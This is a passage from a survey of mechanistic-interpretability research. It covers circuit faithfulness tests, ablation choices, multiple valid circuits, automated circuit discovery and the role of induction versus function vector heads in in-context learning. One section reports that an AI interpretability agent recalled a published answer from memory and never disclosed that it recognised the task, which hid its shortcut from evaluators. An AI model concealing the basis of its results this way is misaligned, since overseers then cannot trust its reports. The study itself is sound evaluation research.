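- Independence: after removing the circuit, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores.
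- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path added to it.

The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none.

These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they may seem. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores below the model, not by how much, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower would fail. Shi and colleagues describe the tests as idealised, and they found that the circuits were far better than random parts of the model.

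The minimality result also doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because Shi and colleagues remove one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, without also removing a set $K$. In the OR model, their test would mark every connection in both chains as unnecessary, although the model needs one chain or the other. A circuit that correctly includes backups is therefore likely to fail the test. Some connections do seem to be surplus, since removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how closely they approximated the model.

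### The score depends on how the rest is ablated

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring ones, and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit using different methods.

The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated individual connections instead. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ignoring the token positions in the circuit's definition also lowered the scores. Across combinations of these choices, results ranged from below 0%, where the circuit scores the wrong name higher than the right one, to above 100%, where it favours the right name by a wider margin than the full model does.

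Wang and colleagues drew their circuit as connections at specific positions, so that combination is the closest to what they proposed. Its median score was well over 100%. A score that high is also a failure of faithfulness, because the circuit must be missing something that normally lowers the model's score.

The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute each mean, and differed between the two orders of the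 names.

Scores on individual prompts varied widely even with the method fixed. Some reached tens of thousands of percent, but these extremes probably mean little. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The spread among typical prompts is more of a problem, because the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so many prompts scored far from the 87% average.

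Miller and colleagues explained some of this sensitivity using a model with a known algorithm. The model was built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation deletes the information and breaks the model.

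The connection belongs to the circuit only if tracking position is part of the task. The same applies to "Mary" and "John", where mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next and so tests only how the model selects between the names. Zero ablation also tests how the model comes to predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine which circuit is best.

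This is a fair reply for the choice between zeros and means, which correspond to different questions about the model. It doesn't apply to the number of sentences used to compute a mean or the order of averaging, because nobody would choose those to ask a different question. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing exactly how it was calculated, and small differences between two circuits' scores mean very little.

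### The same circuit on other sentences

All of these scores come from the kind of sentence that researchers used to find the circuit. Nainani and colleagues measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so that 1 is a perfect match. They compared the original sentences with the ones that mention "Mary" two or three times:

| Mentions of the indirect object | Original circuit | With added connections | Connections added |
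|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.895 | – | – |
| Two | 1.285 | 0.765 | 10 |
| Three | 2.586 | 0.778 | 20 |

The original circuit scores too high on the new sentences because the ablation keeps it from detecting that "Mary" is repeated. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking" (S2 is the second mention of the subject), and the original scores could not have revealed it.

Adding connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads corrects most of the error, although the circuit then scores somewhat too low. A good faithfulness score on the original sentences is therefore weak evidence for how the heads work on other sentences.

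The experiment also revealed a possible addition to the three-step algorithm. When both names repeat, the model does better if the indirect object came first. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. Nainani and colleagues suspect this helps the model choose which repeated name to suppress, but they left a detailed study for later.

Changing one noun can matter too. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small usually fails when the object is "the keys", and that a sparse-autoencoder feature for cryptographic keys was active on most of the failures. Ablating the feature left accuracy on those prompts about as low as before (4.4%, down from 6.7%), which suggests that it wasn't the cause. A circuit that explains the model's behaviour should reproduce these failures as well as the successes, and an average over many objects can't show whether it does.

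### More than one circuit can fit

Several different circuits can pass the same test equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine a unique value for each of its parameters.

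One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". These are different algorithms because their intermediate results differ, even though their answers always agree.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

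They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. A match counted only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

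These counts overstate the problem for language models in some respects. The 85 circuits counted as perfect because they gave the right answers on their own, which tests only faithfulness. A completeness test would probably rule out many of them, as it rules out $C_1$ in the OR model. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. The researchers accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

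The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed a demanding test based on interventions. The greater-than task is a milder example in a real language model, since an automatic search found a different set of heads that performs almost as well as the published one.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable when the goal is to predict what an ablation will do, but it is less help in defending the claim that GPT-2 small finds "Mary" by one particular algorithm, because that claim excludes the alternatives.

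### Hand-found circuits as an answer key

Tracing these circuits by hand was slow, so researchers began to automate the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with the whole model as its circuit $H$ and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the circuit's predictions move from the model's. It deletes the connection for good if

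$$D(M \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that connection, $D$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the researcher. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

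To score the algorithm more generally, the researchers used the published circuits as the right answers. They measured how well ACDC separated connections inside each published circuit from those outside it, on the ROC-AUC scale where guessing gives 0.5:

| Published circuit | Activations from corrupted prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
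| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |

With zero ablation, the score for the indirect-object circuit is barely better than guessing. This could mean that zero ablation is a bad way to search, or that the search targeted a different circuit from the one Wang and colleagues had found with other ablations. Miller and colleagues found the second problem in the Tracr models, where ACDC had seemed to do badly with corrupted activations because it was scored against the connections that matter under zero ablation. When the reference circuits were defined with the same ablation as the search, ACDC and two rival algorithms all scored perfectly.

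Errors in a hand-found circuit also distort these scores. An algorithm loses points for finding a real connection that the original researchers missed, and for leaving out a superfluous one that they included. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", which introduced ACDC, acknowledges that the published circuits probably contain both kinds of error, and that this limits what its comparison can show.

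ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer, because it keeps what helps a score. On the indirect-object task, it never recovered the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds, which keep many more connections. It can also delete one of two redundant heads, as in the OR model.

One of the circuits ACDC found for the indirect-object task contained only heads from the published circuit, which is a good result, but ACDC missed the negative heads. A 2026 survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, nevertheless states that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuits for indirect objects and greater-than. The missing heads contradict the claim about indirect objects.

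### When the examinee has read the answers

After finding a circuit's components, researchers still have to explain what each one does, and they have started giving this work to AI agents. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 prompts and the list of components in a known circuit, then studied one component at a time. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, using attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

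Across six published analyses, including those of the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, the agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones. But a simpler system did about as well with one fixed batch of results, and it could not run more experiments. The comparison measured only final answers, so the agent's tests of its ideas on new prompts did not count.

Some of the disagreements came from errors in the reference labels. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in a later check on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

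Claude could also give one of the answers before seeing any data. When the researchers asked it about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the classes of heads with layer and head numbers. Its recall was good but imperfect, since it named 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads, a role neither has in the published circuit. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit. While analysing the heads, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms, so its prior knowledge would have been easy to miss.

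The researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to find out how much memory contributed. Accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell sharply. If Claude had relied on memory alone, it should have done equally well with pure noise, so it must have used the evidence. Either memory or a real pattern still visible through the noise could explain the flat stretch before the drop.

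An agent can take a shortcut by guessing as well as by remembering. On a different task, Claude guessed something close to the published algorithm from the task description. With so few well-studied circuits, an agent can get much of the answer right by making sensible guesses.

The researchers therefore proposed a test that needs no reference answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the QK parts and the OV parts separately for every pair of heads in a circuit, then checked whether heads in the same class were more interchangeable than heads in different classes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published classes for the indirect-object circuit scored 0.21, compared with an average of 0.03 for the agent's classes and −0.28 for random groupings.

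This independently supports the classes that Wang and colleagues defined by hand, although 0.21 is a modest score. Heads in the same class may be only loosely alike, or swapping them may cause damage unrelated to their roles. For example, a layer 0 head has learned to read a residual stream that contains much less information than the one a layer 3 head reads, so two duplicate-token heads from these layers might not be interchangeable even if they do the same job.

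## Do induction heads explain learning from examples in larger models?

The circuits for indirect objects, years and docstrings each explain one narrow task in one small model. Olsson and colleagues suggested something much broader, that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers.

Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. The term more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model learns from solved examples in the prompt. For example, given "Peru: Lima, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a few-shot learner should continue with "Cairo". They preferred the loss difference because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks, and they expected the two measures to correlate on average.

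### The argument from small models to large ones

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every model they examined with more than one layer has induction heads, including models with 13 billion parameters.
2. The heads form in the same short window of training in which the token-loss difference jumps.
3. In small models, ablating the heads removes much of the token-loss difference.
4. In a large model, some of the same heads also match patterns more abstract than repeated tokens.
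5. The measurements look alike in small and large models, with no sign that another mechanism takes over.
6. So induction heads probably account for most in-context learning in large models too.

Olsson and colleagues graded each line of evidence separately. These are their grades for large models:

| Evidence | That the heads do some of it | That they do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and jump appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
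| Changing the architecture moves both | Weak, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | None | None |
| Examples of abstract matching | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Medium, mechanistic | None |
| Continuity with small models | Analogy | Analogy |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on step 5. Olsson and colleagues ask where the mechanism would change between small and large models, and why none of their measurements shows such a change. They accept that extrapolating over several orders of magnitude calls for caution.

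### Matching by meaning

Literal copying doesn't help much with the capitals, because a plain induction head would match the colon after "Egypt" with the earlier colons and promote "Lima" and "Tokyo". Olsson and colleagues suggested that heads in large models can match more loosely. If the text contains A\* followed by B\*, and a later A resembles A\*, such a head would help the model predict a B that resembles B\*.

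The researchers found examples in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, among heads that also do prefix matching on random tokens. One of these heads helps with translation. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next, even where the word order differs. Its copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

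Another head matches pairs of words by category. Each line of the prompt has a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a colon and a number from 0 to 3 that labels the combination. At the colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, compared with about a quarter if its attention were spread evenly over the lines.

The second example is a few-shot task, so induction heads can at least take part in few-shot learning. But the team chose these heads as interesting cases and didn't ablate them, so the examples don't show how much the model relies on them.

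### A second kind of head

In 2023, two research teams offered another explanation of few-shot learning. They found that a few attention heads carry a compact description of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even without useful examples in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model. They used 26 tasks to identify the function vector heads and another 19 to test the effects of ablation.

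Their induction score for a head $h$ is close to Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score. They used 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$:

$$S_I(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's attention from one token to another. They divided the sum by the head's total attention to get a score between 0 and 1, and averaged this score over 1,000 random sequences.

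The function vector score measures what a head's output does. For a task $t$, they averaged the head's output over ordinary prompts to get $\bar h_t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might contain "Peru: Tokyo, Japan: Lima", and ran the model on this corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ with and without the averaged output:

$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde p \mid h := \bar h_t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

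Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$. If the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 when the head's average output is restored, the head scores 0.15. This is denoising, but it uses the head's average output over clean runs instead of its output from a single clean run.

The comparison is a little uneven because the induction score measures only where a head attends, whereas the function vector score selects heads that already improve answers on few-shot tasks. Ablating the function vector heads would probably do some harm even on new tasks, so the results of ablating the induction heads are more informative.

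### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt gave each head an induction score and a function vector score, and counted the top 2% on each as induction heads and function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models the two groups didn't overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads score around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

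This matters when researchers ablate many heads at once. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so a head at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score ranks between about 50th and 100th. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore also remove many of the function vector heads.

In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function vector heads. They then repeated the experiment "with exclusion", skipping any induction head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors and any function vector head that was also in the top 2% for induction.

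In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still reduced it substantially, even with the strongest induction heads left intact. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that scored highly as both induction heads and function vector heads.

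Other heads can compensate for missing ones, so an ablation that does no harm is weak evidence that the ablated heads do nothing. *The Communication Map of a Transformer (2026)* reports that ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from repetition in random text, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%), so a larger model can lose its strongest induction heads and keep nearly all of this gain.

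Yin and Steinhardt removed far more heads, up to 20% of the model. In the larger models, these ablations reduced the token-loss difference more than ablating function vector heads did, so they clearly had an effect. The result shows only that a large model can do these few-shot tasks without most of its other induction heads as long as the main function vector heads are working.

### Two measures under one name

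Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. Few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function vector heads, while the token-loss difference depends more on induction heads. Earlier ablations also did not separate the two kinds of head, which are correlated.

In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. This contradicts step 5 of the scaling argument, because the mechanism's importance did change with size. The change appeared in few-shot accuracy, which Olsson and colleagues hadn't used to compare models.

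Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in newly trained 3-billion-parameter models, and their results help to explain it. They measured how much ablation increased the loss at each position in a text. Ablating function vector heads increased the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. When they ablated induction heads, the increase kept growing as the text went on.

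If an ablation adds 0.3 nats to the loss at both token 50 and token 500, the model predicts both worse, but the token-loss difference doesn't change. A function vector head can therefore help prediction throughout a text and barely affect this measure. In Kapl and colleagues' conventionally trained model, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for late tokens.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated the two measures by changing how they trained a model with 1 billion parameters. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens repeated an earlier pair in the text, they left its second token out of the loss. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens and greatly weakened the training signal for copying.

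The model trained with the new method was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random tokens. The number of excluded tokens didn't cause the drop. In a shorter control run, excluding the same number of tokens at random left accuracy at 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for the new method.

The team then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks in which the model has to generate an answer instead of copying it, as with the capitals:

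| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second row matters because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. The ordinary model got part of its score by copying answers from the examples.

Over the same training run, the new model's token-loss difference got worse. When the researchers recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, both models improved with training, and the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The jump that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads therefore seems to be mostly an improvement in copying.

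The accuracies in this experiment are low, and the main comparison used one training run per method. Two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### From induction to function vectors

Even if trained models don't rely on induction heads for few-shot tasks, they might need them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the heads of seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

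Few-shot accuracy also began to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector heads did. Induction heads may therefore produce some of the model's early few-shot ability, with function vector heads taking over that role later.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the change. The first is that induction is a simple mechanism that makes the more effective function vector mechanism easier to learn, but this doesn't explain the few function vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that the heads that change combine induction with other functions, so their induction scores fall as their attention is divided. If so, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but ablating them did considerable harm.

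They suggested testing the first idea by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Their altered model had one head with a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, yet function vector heads still formed and still mattered for few-shot tasks. Few-shot ability also emerged at about the same time in both models. So neither development requires a large, sudden increase in induction heads first. The altered model did keep some weaker prefix matching, so the experiment can't rule out that a little induction helps.

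### Tasks that still depend on induction

Induction heads still matter when the answer is in the context and the model has to find the right copy of it. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested this with sequences in which a token has several possible successors. Suppose a sequence consists of the blocks P Q R, Q R P and R Q P in random order. P follows R in the second block, and Q follows R in the third. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed R can't predict which comes next, so it needs information about the current block. In harder sequences, the blocks themselves formed larger repeating groups.

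Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict such sequences. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the drop wasn't just a result of zeroing that many heads.

Over the course of a sequence, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right block, but those in early layers didn't. Context matching heads, as the team calls them, help the later heads by carrying forward information about preceding tokens. When the team ablated one such head, 13.4, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, induction head 14.3 still attended mostly to successors of the current token but could no longer pick out those from the right block.

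The same adaptive heads work on ordinary sentences. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo, head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco" after "San", while the early head 2.3 attended about equally to both. The researchers reproduced some of their experiments in small Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 models. These heads are good evidence for step 4 of the scaling argument, that induction can become more flexible than literal copying.

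*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each list followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct next letter 98% of the time. Ablating 50 induction heads lowered this to 28%, compared with 90% for 50 random heads.

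Larger ablations gave less clear results. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model scored 0.25 after losing 100 induction heads and 0.00 after losing 100 random heads, probably because either ablation damaged the model too much for the comparison to be informative.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, present the strongest evidence against Yin and Steinhardt. They gave Llama-3-8B examples labelled "Foo" if they fitted a pattern and "Bar" if they didn't, then asked for the label of a new one, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They ablated either the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 31 heads) or the same number of random heads from the same layers. In a third condition, they left the heads running but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens.

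| Pattern, with ten examples | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Only the induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters such as K T K T | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Letters such as K T T T | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Letters such as K T R T K | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs by category, first set | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
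| Word pairs by category, second set | 99.4% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 97.7% |

On ordinary language tasks, ablating induction heads brought the model's few-shot performance close to its performance without examples. Crosbie and Shutova also studied InternLM2-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, and drew the same conclusion for both models.

Yin and Steinhardt object that this study didn't separate induction heads from function vector heads. The third condition partly addresses this. If the heads mattered only for some unrelated job, blocking the induction pattern should have done little harm, but it accounts for 82% to 95% of the damage on the letter patterns. It accounts for only 57% on the word pairs, where the categories depend on meaning, and the rest might come from function vectors. A function vector head might also read the labels in the examples through the same attention pattern, in which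 case blocking the pattern would disable both mechanisms.

The two studies also used different tasks. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" are always in the prompt, so a model can find the answer by attending to the label of a similar example. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement, but the evidence on the letter patterns is mixed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning (2025)*, whose experiments include Llama-3.1-8B, reports that ablating three induction heads improved performance on the same three kinds of pattern.

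Even together, induction heads and function vector heads may not fully explain how larger models learn from examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization (2025)* studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2+2=5". Some heads pick up the rule "add one" from the examples and write it at the next equals sign, much as an induction head passes on a token. The researchers found such heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, and none of these heads were function vector heads.

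### More induction heads, no better learning

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, training a model to form more of them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. At the start, a snippet accompanied half the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse or mixed the two directions. Every version used the same amount of computation as training on natural text alone.

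The snippets made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best version with snippets averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the natural-text model. On 19 tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, the models performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in the average score on those 19 tasks:

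| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With repeated snippets: induction heads | With repeated snippets: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz distinguish a mechanism that researchers can detect from one that is "load-bearing", meaning that performance suffers without it. They suggest that the snippets produced heads that could stand in for one another.

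The evidence is weaker for the largest model. The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the natural-text model had 12 heads with positive copying scores and the snippet-trained model had 6. The natural-text model's better score therefore doesn't show that extra induction heads are useless. The snippets also displaced some natural text, which could have lowered performance on its own. Because the ablations didn't exclude function vector heads, part of the 19.5% may be due to them.

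### What holds at larger sizes

Researchers have found induction heads in Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, and ablating them hurts performance on tasks that depend on finding and copying something from the context. The later heads in Qwen can also use much more context than the two-layer circuit could.

The share of few-shot learning that Olsson and colleagues credited to induction heads did not hold in larger models. It depends on the task and on how the model was built. Kapl and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter model by starting with four layers and repeatedly duplicating layers, and another that runs a block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than a conventional model did. In the model with duplicated layers, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads were copies of two heads from the original four layers. Even so, in all three models,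 ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did.

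## What carried over from the other three circuits

Larger models also have induction heads, but those heads do less of the few-shot learning than Olsson and colleagues had suggested. A component can therefore recur in a larger model without keeping the importance it had in a small one. For the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits, at least five things could carry over, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others:

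- A kind of component: a larger model also has heads that copy whatever name they attend to.
- Its role: those heads write the answer in the Mary-and-John task.
- The wiring: other heads steer them through their queries, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small.
- A whole circuit: the same roles and connections account for most of the behaviour.
- A lesson about method: for example, path patching still finds the heads that matter.

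### The model-organism argument

Wang and colleagues defended their close study of one small model by comparing it to work on model organisms, the few species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study in depth to learn about many others. They expected a detailed account of one clearly defined task to reveal phenomena that also occur elsewhere. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises, and each is open to an objection:

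1. A narrow task in a small model allows a much more detailed account than a broad behaviour in a large one. But a detailed account can still be wrong or incomplete, as the indirect-object circuit's failure on the hardest completeness test showed.
2. The task picks out a single mechanism. But a task is a human category, and a model may handle different sentences within it in different ways.
3. Separately trained models develop similar mechanisms. Biologists can expect this of related species because they share ancestors. Two language models share only similar architectures, training texts and objectives, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.
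4. The methods still work on larger models. But larger models have many more components, so each may contribute less, and other components may compensate when researchers ablate one.

Wang and colleagues expected phenomena to recur but didn't predict that the 26-head circuit would. Their results in GPT-2 medium, the next model up, gave them an early reason for caution. Again, only a few heads directly influenced the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name, which suggested more complex behaviour than that of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

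### The circuit in GPT-2 medium, and a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They used path patching on 1,000 sentences and worked backwards from the output, as the original study had. They found the same roles and main connections: mover heads that copy the right name, three inhibition heads that act on the movers' queries, and induction and duplicate-token heads that supply the inhibition heads' values.

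One role changed, that of the negative heads. In GPT-2 small, they attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, which works against the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, negative head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit, which helps the right answer. This head had the largest effect of any in the path patching, and it takes its queries from mostly different heads than the movers do.

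Merullo and colleagues then asked whether the model uses the same heads for a task that looks different. In their Colored Objects task, a prompt might describe a green cup, a red ball and a black pen, then ask for the colour of the ball. A solved example comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

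Of the 32 different heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The mover, induction and duplicate-token heads were largely the same, but the movers find their target differently. In place of the inhibition heads, the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the object in the question and pass information about it to the movers. When the researchers blocked this attention, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

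The exact percentage depends on the researchers' cutoff, which was the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. They acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure overlap. But circuits don't always overlap this much. Only 3 of the 18 components in the same model's greater-than circuit also belonged to its indirect-object circuit.

The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one, and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues therefore made the heads act as they do in the Mary-and-John task, by forcing each one to split its attention from the final position equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with negative head 19.1.

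| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the jump to 93.7% doesn't show that the model could have solved the task alone. The negative head's effect is unsurprising because it lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they work mainly through other heads. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from inhibition heads to movers therefore works for colours as well as names, even though the model doesn't use it well.

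The 78% overlap is between two tasks within one model, and the overlap shrinks in larger GPT-2 models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But of the ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL, four behaved as movers on both tasks and one as a negative mover. With more heads available, the model seems to use different heads for the same kind of job. This was a preliminary check of direct effects, so it doesn't show whether the earlier parts of the circuit recur in these models.

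### Stable roles, changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using snapshots from throughout training. They used a gradient-based approximation because patching every connection in every snapshot would have been too slow.

To test whether the indirect-object algorithm recurred, they measured how much of each step came from heads of the expected kind:

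- Name movers and copy suppression heads, as a share of all heads' direct effect on the answer.
- S-inhibition heads, as a share of all heads' effect on the name movers.
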